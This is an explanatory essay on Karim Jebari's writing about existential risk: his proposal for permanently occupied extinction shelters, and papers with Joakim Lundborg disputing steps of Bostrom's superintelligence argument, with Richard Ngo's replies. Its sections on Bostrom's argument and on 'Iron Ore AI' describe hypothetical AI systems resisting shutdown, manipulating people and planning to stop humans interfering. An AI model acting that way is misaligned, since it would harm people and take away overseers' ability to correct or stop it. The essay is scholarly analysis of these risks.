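# Karim Jebari on existential risk and artificial general intelligence

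## Karim Jebari and the argument about AI that he answers

Karim Jebari is a philosopher in Stockholm who writes about threats to humanity's survival and about artificial intelligence (AI). Three of his papers on these subjects stand out. In one, he proposes that countries keep underground shelters permanently occupied, as insurance against causes of extinction that nobody has foreseen. In the other two, he and Joakim Lundborg answer the argument that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made that argument famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Jebari and Lundborg dispute particular steps in Bostrom's argument, without claiming that AI is harmless, and they think people have a better chance of controlling AI than Bostrom's readers tend to suppose.

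### Career and writings

Jebari defended his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Human Enhancement and Technological Uncertainty*, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in December 2014. Most of its seven essays are about the ethics of using technology to extend human abilities. In the seventh, he instead argues for shelters.

By then he already worked at the Institute for Futures Studies, a non-profit research foundation in Stockholm founded in 1973, where he is a researcher today. AI and extinction are a small part of the institute's work. Its list of *Research projects* ranges from criminal networks and welfare states to climate policy and public authorities' use of AI. Between 2023 and 2025 the institute housed the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, which Jebari led before Joe Roussos, another philosopher at the institute, took over. The centre's subjects included social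 collapse, the management of outer space and the identity of emulated minds (human minds copied into a computer). Its funding came through Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Jebari now takes part in PRESCIENT, a new centre at the institute whose researchers aim to forecast how AI and other technologies will affect society.

Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, counts the Mimir Center among the places that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped to inspire. Bostrom founded and directed the institute, and Anders Sandberg, who worked there with him for many years, became a member of the Mimir Center. Sandberg and Jebari had been on the same programme before, at a September 2017 workshop on existential risk for which Sandberg lists a talk by Jebari, "Resetting the tape of history". Jebari and Bostrom therefore disagree within a small field whose members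 know one another and mostly agree that the subject is important.

Lundborg worked in industry when he and Jebari wrote together. He gave his affiliation as Wrapp on their first paper and Meniga on their second, both companies with offices in Stockholm.

PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, records most of what Jebari has published, some of it with co-authors. His main writings on existential risk and AI are:

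- Jebari (2014), *Existential Risks*, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*: the case for shelters.
- Jebari and Lundborg (2018), *The intelligence explosion revisited*, in *Foresight*: the case against a sudden leap in machine intelligence.
- Jebari and Lundborg (2020), *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, in *AI & Society*: the case that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, cannot turn itself into an agent with wider aims.
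- *The Future of Work* (2023), in *Philosophy and Technology*: on AI in the workplace.
- *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), in *The Monist*: on the danger of contact with extraterrestrial civilisations.
- Jebari and Adler (2025), *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper of the Institute for Futures Studies: on whether humanity is living through a period of unusually high extinction risk.
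- *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (2025), in *Political Philosophy*: on the idea that some period has a unique influence over the long-term future.

The first three papers each have two publication years because the journals put them online months before including them in an issue. *Science and Engineering Ethics* accepted the shelter paper in May 2014 and printed it the following year, so some authors cite it as Jebari (2015). *Foresight* published the paper on the intelligence explosion online on 8 October 2018 and in an issue dated 11 March 2019. The publisher dates it to 2019, while the Institute for Futures Studies dates it to 2018, as do Jebari and Lundborg in their next paper. *AI & Society* published the AlphaZero paper online on 13 October 2020 and in its September 2021 issue.

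### Four terms

Jebari defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently and drastically reduces the ability of intelligent life from Earth to create or sustain value. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but a future in which machines kept some people alive and permanently took away their power to shape what happens could also qualify. Jebari places existential catastrophes within a wider class of global catastrophes, which kill at least ten million people on at least two continents. A pandemic could kill many times that number without being existential if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss would not be permanent.

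Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. A single system could draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and plan a chemistry experiment. Some writers define it more strictly. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, reserves the term for a machine that no human can outdo at any cognitive task. The concept is unsettled enough that Jebari's own institute has a project from 2025 to 2028 on what AGI is and how to tell whether it is emerging in a system.

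Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect far better than the best human minds across many general domains. A machine that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at negotiation and the best engineers at design would count, but a chess program would not, however well it played. Jebari and Lundborg also use the word in a much narrower sense, for a machine that beats all humans at a single aim. DeepMind's AlphaZero is superintelligent in this sense because no human can match it at getting chess pieces into a winning position. Their opposite example is a cat, which can act in many kinds of situations but isn't superintelligent at anything. People who hear "superintelligent" tend to picture a mind with broad aims as well as great skill, and *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* uses the narrow sense to try to separate the two.

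An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that AI causes by improving itself or building better successors. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first such machine needs a year to build its successor and that every generation works twice as fast as the one before. The waiting times are then 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, and

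1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

However many generations there are, they all arrive within two years. Now suppose that each step takes a full year because the problems get harder as fast as the machines get better. The machines still improve without limit, but ten generations take ten years, and people have time to notice and respond. Both patterns are compatible with machines helping to design machines, which is why so much of the later dispute is about speed. An intelligence explosion is also called a "singularity" or "fast takeoff", as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* Some researchers have moved on to planning for one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges people to get ready now for consequences such as new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI.

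### Bostrom's argument in steps

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than the slogan that AI will kill everyone. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, states it as the thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is itself a serious possibility. A default outcome is what happens unless somebody succeeds in preventing it. Taken together with the summary that Jebari and Lundborg give at the start of their AlphaZero paper, the reasoning runs as follows:

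1. People will eventually build a machine more intelligent than any human.
2. The machine will also be better than people at improving machines. It will improve itself or build successors, each gain will make the next one easier, and the result will be far more intelligent than any human or human organisation.
3. The machine will be a general agent, able to act in many different kinds of situation.
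4. Its goals may differ from ours.
5. People will not be able simply to switch it off, because it can foresee the attempt and act first.
6. So unless people make sure of its goals beforehand, an existential catastrophe is a plausible outcome.

Bostrom supports step 4 with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's level of ability does not determine its final goals. A very capable machine could have a goal that seems pointless to people. The standard example is a machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, which grows more intelligent and comes into conflict with people over resources it could turn into paperclips.

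Step 5 rests on a further claim, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, perfecting one's technology and acquiring resources. Even without a fear of death, the paperclip machine would have reason to resist its operators, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. Jebari and Lundborg separate the argument from films such as *Terminator*, and they point out that an AI without a body could, in theory, get its way by manipulating people.

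Many short versions of the argument leave step 3 unstated, but step 5 depends on it. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has never done anything to protect its power supply, because its goal concerns only the board. Greater skill at chess would not change that. A machine would resist being switched off only if its goals extended beyond one task and had some bearing on what people do to it.

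### The steps that Jebari and Lundborg dispute

Jebari and Lundborg accept that machines may surpass people and that a superintelligent machine with the wrong motivations could pose an existential risk, so neither AI paper disputes step 1 or step 4.

In their 2018 paper, Jebari and Lundborg mainly challenge the speed of step 2. They distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools and technology, and conclude that if machines overtook people in techne, the change would probably be drawn out. They infer that human organisations could control AI, which also challenges step 5. Linking speed to control is sensible, because Bostrom worries partly that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over every rival. That is much easier for a system that pulls ahead in a week than for one that does so over thirty years while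 competitors and governments keep pace. But machines would still overtake people in a slow transition, and the conclusion about control holds only if people use the extra time well, which a long transition does not guarantee.

The 2020 paper is about step 3. Jebari and Lundborg consider three ways a machine might become a general agent. In the first, which they call spontaneous emergence, a specialised AI becomes a general agent as a by-product of improving itself. They argue that this cannot happen, because a machine whose desires concern a single domain has nothing to derive broader ones from. In the second, accidental emergence, developers build a general agent while believing it is specialised. Jebari and Lundborg think this is unlikely, but say they do not defend that view in the paper. In the third, developers build a general agent on purpose, and Jebari and Lundborg concede that this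 may well be possible.

So even if the 2020 argument succeeds completely, it rules out only one of three ways step 3 could come true. How much that matters depends on whether anyone will want to build general agents. Jebari and Lundborg cite the economist Robin Hanson for the view that developers are unlikely to build general agency into AI explicitly. If Hanson is right, the main worry is general agency that nobody planned, and ruling out one way it could arise is a real gain. But if developers set out to make general agents, step 3 comes true by design, and whether agency could also emerge spontaneously loses most of its practical importance.

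The argument that Jebari and Lundborg answer may also not match Bostrom's text closely. In the passage they quote, Bostrom warns that agent-like behaviour might emerge from powerful search processes, such as a program that looks through a vast number of possible plans for one that meets a user's criterion. He suggests that it may be better to create agents on purpose. A search that turns up a plan with agent-like features differs from a chess program that improves itself until it acquires wider goals, so an argument against the chess program's transformation does not automatically apply to the search.

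The two papers also define intelligence differently. In 2018, Jebari and Lundborg use the word to mean an individual's cognitive capacity, which they contrast with techne. In 2020, they use it to mean the ability to change the world to attain one's goals, which is close to what they had earlier called techne. On the 2020 definition, step 5 follows almost immediately from step 2, because a machine far better than any organisation at attaining its goals would be hard to stop. On the 2018 definition, a machine could be highly intelligent and still lack the laboratories, money and allies it would need to prevail.

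Despite these differences, Jebari and Lundborg draw much the same practical lesson both times. In 2018 they recommend work on strategies for controlling AI over strategies that assume control is impossible. In 2020 they call their result good news, but warn against complacency and ask for measures to monitor and guide how AI develops.

The shelter paper is not part of this dispute. In it, Jebari lists thermonuclear war, bioweapons and geoengineering gone wrong as examples of new dangers from human activity, but not AI. He focuses there on dangers that no such list includes.

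## Shelters against extinction threats that nobody foresees

Most work on human extinction is about reducing particular dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Jebari uses the term "black swan extinction event" for a possible cause of extinction that nobody has foreseen. He takes "black swan" from the economist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for rare, high-impact events outside normal expectations. Taleb thinks such events become more common as technology advances and the world grows more interconnected.

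The case for spending money on unforeseen threats rests on how much extinction would destroy. A catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 80 million to rebuild, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. There could be trillions of these, since mammal species typically last about ten million years. Jebari therefore supports funding a shelter that would save only about 150 people.

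### Risks without probabilities

Probabilistic risk analysis works from a list of possible events. The analyst gives each event a probability *p* and a loss *L*, and adds up the products:

expected loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

An event that nobody has thought of has no term in the sum, so precautions against it look worthless. The analyst could add a term for "everything else" and guess its probability, but would still not know which precautions reduce that probability.

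Jebari takes his alternative from engineering. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had argued that risk analysis works poorly even for a nuclear power plant, because complex systems tend to fail through unforeseen circumstances, gaps in theory, heavier loads than planned and human error. Jebari thinks extinction could happen in the same ways. An attempt to cool the planet might go wrong because climate science is incomplete, or a nuclear war might coincide with unusual volcanic activity. Engineers expect such failures and give up some performance to protect against their own mistaken assumptions. Jebari adopts two of their methods, safety factors and safety barriers.

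### Safety factors and safety barriers

A safety factor is the ratio between the greatest load a structure can bear and the load its operators allow. In Jebari's example, a bridge can bear 100 tons. If the operators limit traffic to 50 tons, the safety factor is 2, and if they limit it to 10 tons, it is 10. If hidden corrosion that nobody foresaw then cuts the bridge's strength to 60 tons, the bridge still stands under either limit.

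Humanity already has something like a safety factor, because there are billions of people and they live almost everywhere. Jebari thinks diversity helps too. Farmers prefer animals that grow fast, so their herds become alike, and one new pathogen could kill a large share of them. He warns against choosing a kind of diversity to suit one threat, such as varied immune systems to survive a pandemic, because nobody knows which kind will matter.

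A safety barrier is a physical or institutional protection that prevents a failure or limits the damage. Each barrier should be enough by itself, independent of the others so that one failure doesn't cause another, and as different from the others as possible. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out. Modern examples include lifeboats and reactors that shut down without an operator.

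Independence matters more than it may seem. As an illustration, take three barriers that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 times.

Now suppose that one time in a hundred a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all three. Each barrier still fails one time in ten overall, so when the power is on its chance of failing is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. The chance that all three fail becomes

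0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or about once in 93 times.

The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each barrier's failures, yet it makes total failure almost eleven times as likely. A shelter therefore works as a last barrier only to the extent that whatever kills people outside cannot reach the people inside.

### The shelter

Jebari proposes that every rich or middle-income country build at least one underground shelter and keep it occupied at all times. Each would hold about 150 people aged 18 to 40. The number is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's proposed limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. The state would draft residents at random, as American courts draft jurors, and pay them a small amount. It would screen out people likely to react badly to confinement and replace the residents every year or so. A small permanent staff would include engineers, doctors,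 psychologists and horticulturalists.

Most features of the design answer a particular danger:

| Feature | Danger it answers |
|---|---|
| Remote site | Nuclear strikes on cities and bases; hostile groups after a social collapse |
| Underground rooms | Radiation |
| Water from a confined aquifer | Contaminated surface water |
| Hydroponic crops and fish tanks, with provisions for decades | A surface that stays uninhabitable for years |
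| Small nuclear reactor | Running out of diesel while lamps and pumps need constant power |
| Gardens, exercise, maintenance work and ample space | Depression, boredom and conflict |
| Frozen fertilised eggs | Too little genetic variety among the survivors |
| Doors that residents can seal from inside | Infected or hostile people forcing their way in |
| A temporary automatic lock, or a majority vote before opening | Residents rushing out to find relatives |
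| Solar cells, manufacturing equipment, manuals and databases | Rebuilding after earlier generations have used up the easily mined coal and oil |

The most important feature of such a shelter is that people live in it permanently. Jebari imagines an engineered microbe that spreads through the air, kills most of the people it infects and takes a long time to cause symptoms. By the time anyone noticed the outbreak, some of the people fleeing to an empty shelter would already be carrying the microbe. Residents who had moved in before the microbe existed would be safe. The same reasoning applies to any disaster that comes without warning, as black swans do almost by definition.

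Rotation partly undermines this protection. New residents would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine, but a microbe that stays undetected for longer could enter with them. Suppose a microbe spreads unnoticed for three months and gets through quarantine. A shelter that changes its whole crew once a year has a one-in-four chance of doing so during those months. If four shelters changed crews on the same day, either all of them or none would be exposed. If they spaced their changes three months apart, only one would take in new people during that period. Countries would therefore benefit from coordinating their crew changes, which Jebari does not discuss.

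The proposal has two other inconsistencies. Jebari wants the shelter's location to be a state secret, but if 150 drafted citizens leave every year, there will be 4,500 former residents after thirty years. He also says supplies must last for decades, and gives the example of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to leave long-lived fallout. He says it would make an area lethal for about sixty years, but the reactor he suggests runs for thirty. Better planning could fix both problems, and Jebari calls his proposal a conceptual sketch.

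### What it would cost

The main alternative Jebari considers is a colony on the Moon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had estimated that a base for four people would cost $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run. Jebari takes 80 as the smallest population from which humanity could recover, so he multiplies these costs by 20, which gives $700 billion to build and about $150 billion a year to run. He suspects the true cost would be two or three times higher.

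Jebari bases his estimate of the shelter's cost on an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would cost $20 billion, one thirty-fifth as much as the Moon colony.

Multiplying by twenty could make the estimate too high or too low. Eighty people don't need twenty landing sites or twenty habitat designs, so the cost per person should fall. But a refuge has to survive without deliveries from Earth, and Jebari's $700 billion leaves out the industry needed for that. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident per year. At that rate, 80 people would need 144 tonnes a year and would have far fewer workers to make it. Turyshev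 also finds that nobody yet knows whether people could bear and raise healthy children in low gravity, and concludes that it is not yet possible to give a date for a fully independent population off Earth. These findings support Jebari's doubts about space colonies.

The cost estimate for the shelter is weaker. A submarine carries its food and stays under water for months, so its price includes no farm and no provision for decades of isolation. The factor of ten is a safety margin Jebari chose. He gives no running costs, which could easily exceed the construction cost for a shelter that must always be occupied. If they were 21 per cent of the construction cost each year, as for the Moon base, they would come to $4.2 billion a year, or $126 billion over thirty years.

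The shelter would still be far cheaper than the colony. *help us make civilizational refuges happen*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum for people to build refuges, similarly argues that a Mars colony would cost many times more, offer little extra safety and be a harder place to rebuild from. But being cheaper than a Moon colony is a weak reason to build a shelter. A government with $20 billion to spend would be choosing between a shelter and, say, vaccines or food reserves, and Jebari doesn't compare these options.

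### How many founders

Jebari cites a genetic study of the first Americans for the figure of 80, but the study does not support it. In *On the Number of New World Founders*, Hey (2005) used nine stretches of DNA to estimate that the founding population had an "effective size" of about 70. Effective size is the size of an idealised population in which chance would alter gene frequencies as fast as it did in the real one. It is usually smaller than the number of people alive, because some have no children and others have many. An effective size of 70 could easily mean a few hundred people. Moreover, the estimate is for one migration that succeeded, so it doesn't show how few founders would have been enough.

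The estimate has also changed. In *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) put the effective size at around 250, with a credible interval reaching into the thousands. The lowest earlier estimate they list is 42 to 140, and the highest is 1,000 to 5,400.

Simulations of interstellar voyages estimate the minimum population more directly. In Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017), a crew of 150 shrank to about a third of its size in 200 years, and about a fifth of its members showed some inbreeding. In longer runs, the crew died out after about 470 years on average. The follow-up, *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), found that 98 people could last 6,300 years under strict rules about who has children with whom. A starship limits how far its population can grow, but people leaving a shelter after a few decades would have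 a whole planet to repopulate. For Jebari's purpose, 150 people with a store of frozen eggs may well be enough genetically, but nobody has shown that 80 is the threshold.

Skills may limit a refuge more than genetic diversity does. Robin Hanson, who also recommends refuges, thinks a hundred people could not sustain an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Jebari would instead choose citizens at random, train them in gardening, medicine and mechanics, and equip them to restart industry quickly. If Hanson is right, much of that equipment would break down before there were enough people to maintain it.

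### Would a shelter make the difference?

A shelter can work as planned without affecting whether humanity survives. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) points out that a shelter helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when the survivors outside could not. Beckstead considers fourteen proposed kinds of catastrophe and finds that most fail the second or third condition.

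Some catastrophes would kill the people in the shelter too, such as an alien invasion or a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. Others, such as a nearby supernova, could damage the environment for so long that the residents would have nowhere to return to. After an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, many people would probably survive outside the shelter, since there are more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, submarine crews who spend months under water, and bunkers in Switzerland with room for the country's entire population.

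Beckstead finds only two cases in which people in a shelter might be the only survivors of a period of intense destruction, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb, and doubts both. A pandemic would have to reach even uncontacted peoples, and no one is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb. Beckstead thinks shelters look more useful after a famine or social collapse, when a well-supplied and already organised group might achieve what scattered survivors could not.

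Jebari can answer that he is concerned with threats nobody has foreseen. Beckstead replies that if shelters are of little use against the known threats, we should assume by default that they are of little use against unknown ones. This induction is shaky, because the fourteen known threats are the ones people managed to imagine, and the unforeseen ones may be different. But Beckstead's reasons for doubting shelters are better evidence about unforeseen threats than the sample is. For a shelter to prevent extinction, the threat, foreseen or not, has to kill even the most isolated people on the surface, spare people underground, and end before their supplies run out. Jebari says that shelters would help in a wide range of scenarios, but he never shows that many scenarios meet all three conditions.

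Mirror bacteria come close to being an unforeseen threat, because researchers began to take them seriously only after these papers appeared. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made any. If they spread through soil, water and animals, they could reach people whom an ordinary pandemic would miss, but filtered air might keep them out of a shelter. *Last Line of Defense* proposes shelters with filters in series that would cut the concentration of bacteria in the air by a factor of 10¹⁴. This kind of case would support Jebari's argument, since a shelter built for no particular threat would already have had some of the right features. But the bacteria might never go away, and then the residents could not safely come out. Even the proposal's author thinks most effort should go into prevention for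 now.

Beckstead lists runaway AI among the catastrophes that would kill even people in shelters, because a powerful hostile force could find and destroy the shelters. Jebari's paper does not discuss runaway AI. Beckstead's reasoning applies to an AI that hunts survivors, but an AI could also cause a disaster without pursuing anyone, for example by bringing down the systems that supply food and power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that devastated global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left. A shelter might help in this kind of disaster for the same reasons it might help after a war.

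### Islands and other designs

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful than Beckstead. Their ideal is "surface-independence", meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. Like Jebari, they want a refuge to be secret and continuously populated. They also point out that an underground refuge would overheat unless it could get rid of its waste heat, a problem Jebari leaves out. His indoor farm makes this worse, because nearly all the electricity its lamps use ends up as heat. For cooling, Baum and colleagues suggest networks of pipes, or a site in ice or near running groundwater. They also consider making food chemically, which takes less energy than growing it under lamps but may be less pleasant to eat.

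Other researchers have looked for refuges among places that already exist. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states by how well they could preserve humanity through a catastrophic pandemic. An island nation has farms, hospitals and far more people than a refuge needs, and because they already live there, keeping it occupied before a disaster costs nothing extra.

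COVID-19 was a mild test of the idea. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, according to figures collected in *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). A study reported in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the pandemic's first two years, although neither is an island. But COVID-19 was far from an extinction threat, and governments had time to close their borders after the first reports.

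Jehn and colleagues reviewed research on seven hazards, including nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions and cyberattacks, and found no country that is resilient to all of them. Australia came closest. It grows plenty of food and is far from most likely nuclear targets, although its alliance with the United States could make it a target. Isolated places also tend to have weaker industry, and many remote islands depend on imported fuel and medicine. For these hazards, preparing a country like Australia or New Zealand seems a better use of money than building a bunker for 150 people, because millions of survivors with working farms would be much more likely to rebuild. A bunker is better only against threats that spread through the air or across the surface before anyone knows to close a border.

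## Whether a specialised AI can turn itself into a general agent

In their 2020 paper, Jebari and Lundborg argue that a specialised AI cannot acquire wide aims of its own by improving itself, a danger that many people have described in detail. Their argument rests on a philosophical theory of action, so the conclusion should hold however the AI works inside.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* exists in two versions. The quotations below come from the preprint, which Jebari posted in December 2019. For the journal version, Jebari and Lundborg reworded the abstract and changed the references, dropping a work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and adding one by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence became a point of dispute.

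### Beliefs, desires and general agency

In the theory they use, an agent acts because it has beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how the world is, and desires set the agent's goals. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, since a better map makes a destination easier to reach but cannot supply one. Philosophers call this theory the belief-desire model, or the Humean theory of action, after David Hume.

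Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Someone who believes it is raining should give up that belief on seeing a dry street, but someone who wants rain has no such reason to stop wanting it.

Jebari and Lundborg follow Dennett in holding that a machine has a desire if ascribing one to it helps people predict what it will do. They don't mean that machines have feelings. They define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

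Jebari and Lundborg think an agent is general if it has productive desires. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce new, more specific desires. A rabbit's hunger, for example, is productive. When the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger makes it want to eat that salad, and if it had other beliefs, its hunger would lead it elsewhere.

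A thermostat is at the other extreme. All it does is switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a set temperature, even if the room is cool and sunlight is warming the thermometer. It never closes the blinds to keep the sun out, though people may think it wants a comfortable room.

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. It then beat a world-champion program in each game, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as desiring to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position, which they distinguish from a desire to win chess matches. If AlphaZero desired to win matches and had the right beliefs, it would try to persuade people to play against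 it.

The paperclip machine's desire is far more productive, though it sounds just as narrow. Combined with a belief that people will interfere, it produces a desire to remove that threat, which could lead to many more desires.

### The argument

Jebari and Lundborg's reasoning has three premises:

1. To become a more general agent, a machine needs more productive desires.
2. New desires come only from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer.
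3. A desire that comes from another desire is never more productive than its source.

Suppose a specialised machine improves itself with no outside influence. All its new desires come from old ones (premise 2), and none is more productive than the desires it started with (premise 3), so the machine stays specialised (premise 1). Spontaneous emergence, in which a specialised AI becomes a general agent through its own self-improvement, therefore cannot happen.

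The conclusion doesn't cover accidental emergence, in which developers build a general agent by mistake. Jebari and Lundborg set this possibility aside as unlikely but don't fully defend that judgement. The conclusion therefore applies to a given danger only if it counts as spontaneous rather than accidental.

### Does generality come from desires?

The paper's own example gives a reason to doubt premise 1. "Iron Ore AI" is an imaginary machine with few beliefs, little intelligence and a desire to produce pig iron from iron ore. Its makers think it is specialised. As it improves its intelligence, it learns that there is ore under people's homes and that people resent having to move, and it starts planning how to stop them from interfering.

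To the makers of Iron Ore AI, this would look like a specialised machine turning itself into a general agent. Jebari and Lundborg say that it was general from the start, much like a dog, and that only its low intelligence held it back. This makes it a case of accidental emergence, which is consistent with their conclusion. But their argument doesn't rule out the machines people worry about, which seem specialised, improve themselves and then act on a much wider scale. It shows only that such machines must have had a productive desire all along.

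Jebari and Lundborg reply that nobody is likely to build such a sophisticated machine by mistake. They think people who see a resemblance to existing AI are attributing productive desires to machines that have only narrow ones. This reply is less reassuring because we have no reliable way to tell the two kinds of desire apart. While Iron Ore AI is still unintelligent, we may predict its behaviour equally well by assuming that it wants to run this furnace or that it wants pig iron. Jebari and Lundborg can say that a desire is a disposition, so it depends on how the machine would behave if it knew more. But then observing a machine's current behaviour cannot establish that it is specialised.

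Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published a reply soon after the paper came out. In the discussion that followed, one reader called the treatment of Iron Ore AI circular. The reader complained that an Iron Ore AI is any machine whose hidden agency leads to dangerous outcomes, and that such machines can be identified only by running them.

Ngo's own reply begins with the claim that a machine can be superintelligent without being general. Jebari and Lundborg had quoted Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals in a wide range of environments. The original has no "its". Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals in general, and their formula adds up its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

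intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more in the sum. AlphaZero would do well in a few environments and badly in most of the others, so by this definition a specialised program cannot be superintelligent.

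Ngo considers whether Jebari and Lundborg might be introducing a new concept, intelligence relative to a particular set of desires, but he thinks it would be misleading. Under this concept, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would count as superintelligent. Similarly, something whose only goal was never to act would achieve it almost everywhere without planning or memory, and would do better at it than people, who get hungry, tired or bored.

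Ngo makes a similar complaint about desires. Jebari and Lundborg observe that a robot vacuum cleaner isn't really trying to clean the room, since it follows simpler instructions that tend to leave the room clean. Ngo agrees, but concludes that there is no point in ascribing any goals to it, because people can predict what it does from the way its designers built it. He argues that if following an instruction were enough for having a desire, rocks would have desires too.

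These two objections do little damage to the argument. Jebari and Lundborg could say that AlphaZero is better than any human at chess and leave out the word "superintelligent". The preprint doesn't contain the misquotation. Ngo calls the dispute over desires mainly semantic, and he agrees that agency and intelligence need separating. Another reader defended the idea of productive desires by comparing a robot that twitches because its code makes it twitch with one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it. The second robot has a reason to protect itself, so it is the only one worth worrying about, whether or not the first has a "desire".

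### Where new desires come from

Premise 2 rests on the different directions of fit of beliefs and desires. People can check a belief about rain by looking out of the window, but what they see can't make them want rain unless they already want something connected with it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that the world can reinforce an agent's beliefs but not its desires.

Animals with productive desires evolved from much simpler organisms, but Jebari and Lundborg don't count this as a counterexample because they regard natural selection as an outside influence, "a kind of 'programmer'". They accept that an AI could become more general through a similar process without human involvement, but they don't expect it to happen, because evolution took billions of years and computer versions of it are slow unless researchers guide them.

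Ngo's most serious objection is that training creates desires too. If desires could come only from other desires, he asks, how would an AI get its first one? He thinks Jebari and Lundborg confuse two processes. In one, an agent works out that something would help it get what it already wants, and so comes to want that as well. In the other, a change to the system itself creates a desire. For example, an AI that learns the video game StarCraft begins with no desires and ends up wanting to win because a training program has adjusted its internal settings.

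AlphaZero's own training shows what is at stake. Its neural network starts with random settings, θ. For each board position, it proposes a probability for every move (**p**) and forecasts the result of the game (v). A search through possible continuations then produces better move probabilities (**π**), and the finished game gives a result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts θ to reduce

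(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second penalises move choices that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the settings from growing too large. At the start of training, nobody could predict the network's moves by assuming that it wants to win. After four hours, the chess version was stronger than Stockfish, the champion program, and by Jebari and Lundborg's own standard it had acquired a desire to win.

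If "the agent" means AlphaZero's network alone, that desire came from an outside influence, the training program, and premise 2 allows outside influences to create any desire. If "the agent" means the network and the training program together, the agent acquired its first desire through an internal process. Ngo concludes that the line between spontaneous and accidental emergence depends on an arbitrary choice about what to call the agent.

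He also considers the possible answer that a network and its training program already make up a general agent, because training can produce so many kinds of behaviour. In that case, he says, Bostrom never described a specialised agent becoming general, because Bostrom's example, an evolutionary search, would also be a general agent on the same grounds. Ngo thinks it is a stretch to call either of them general, since both are simple, blind processes that can give rise to general agents.

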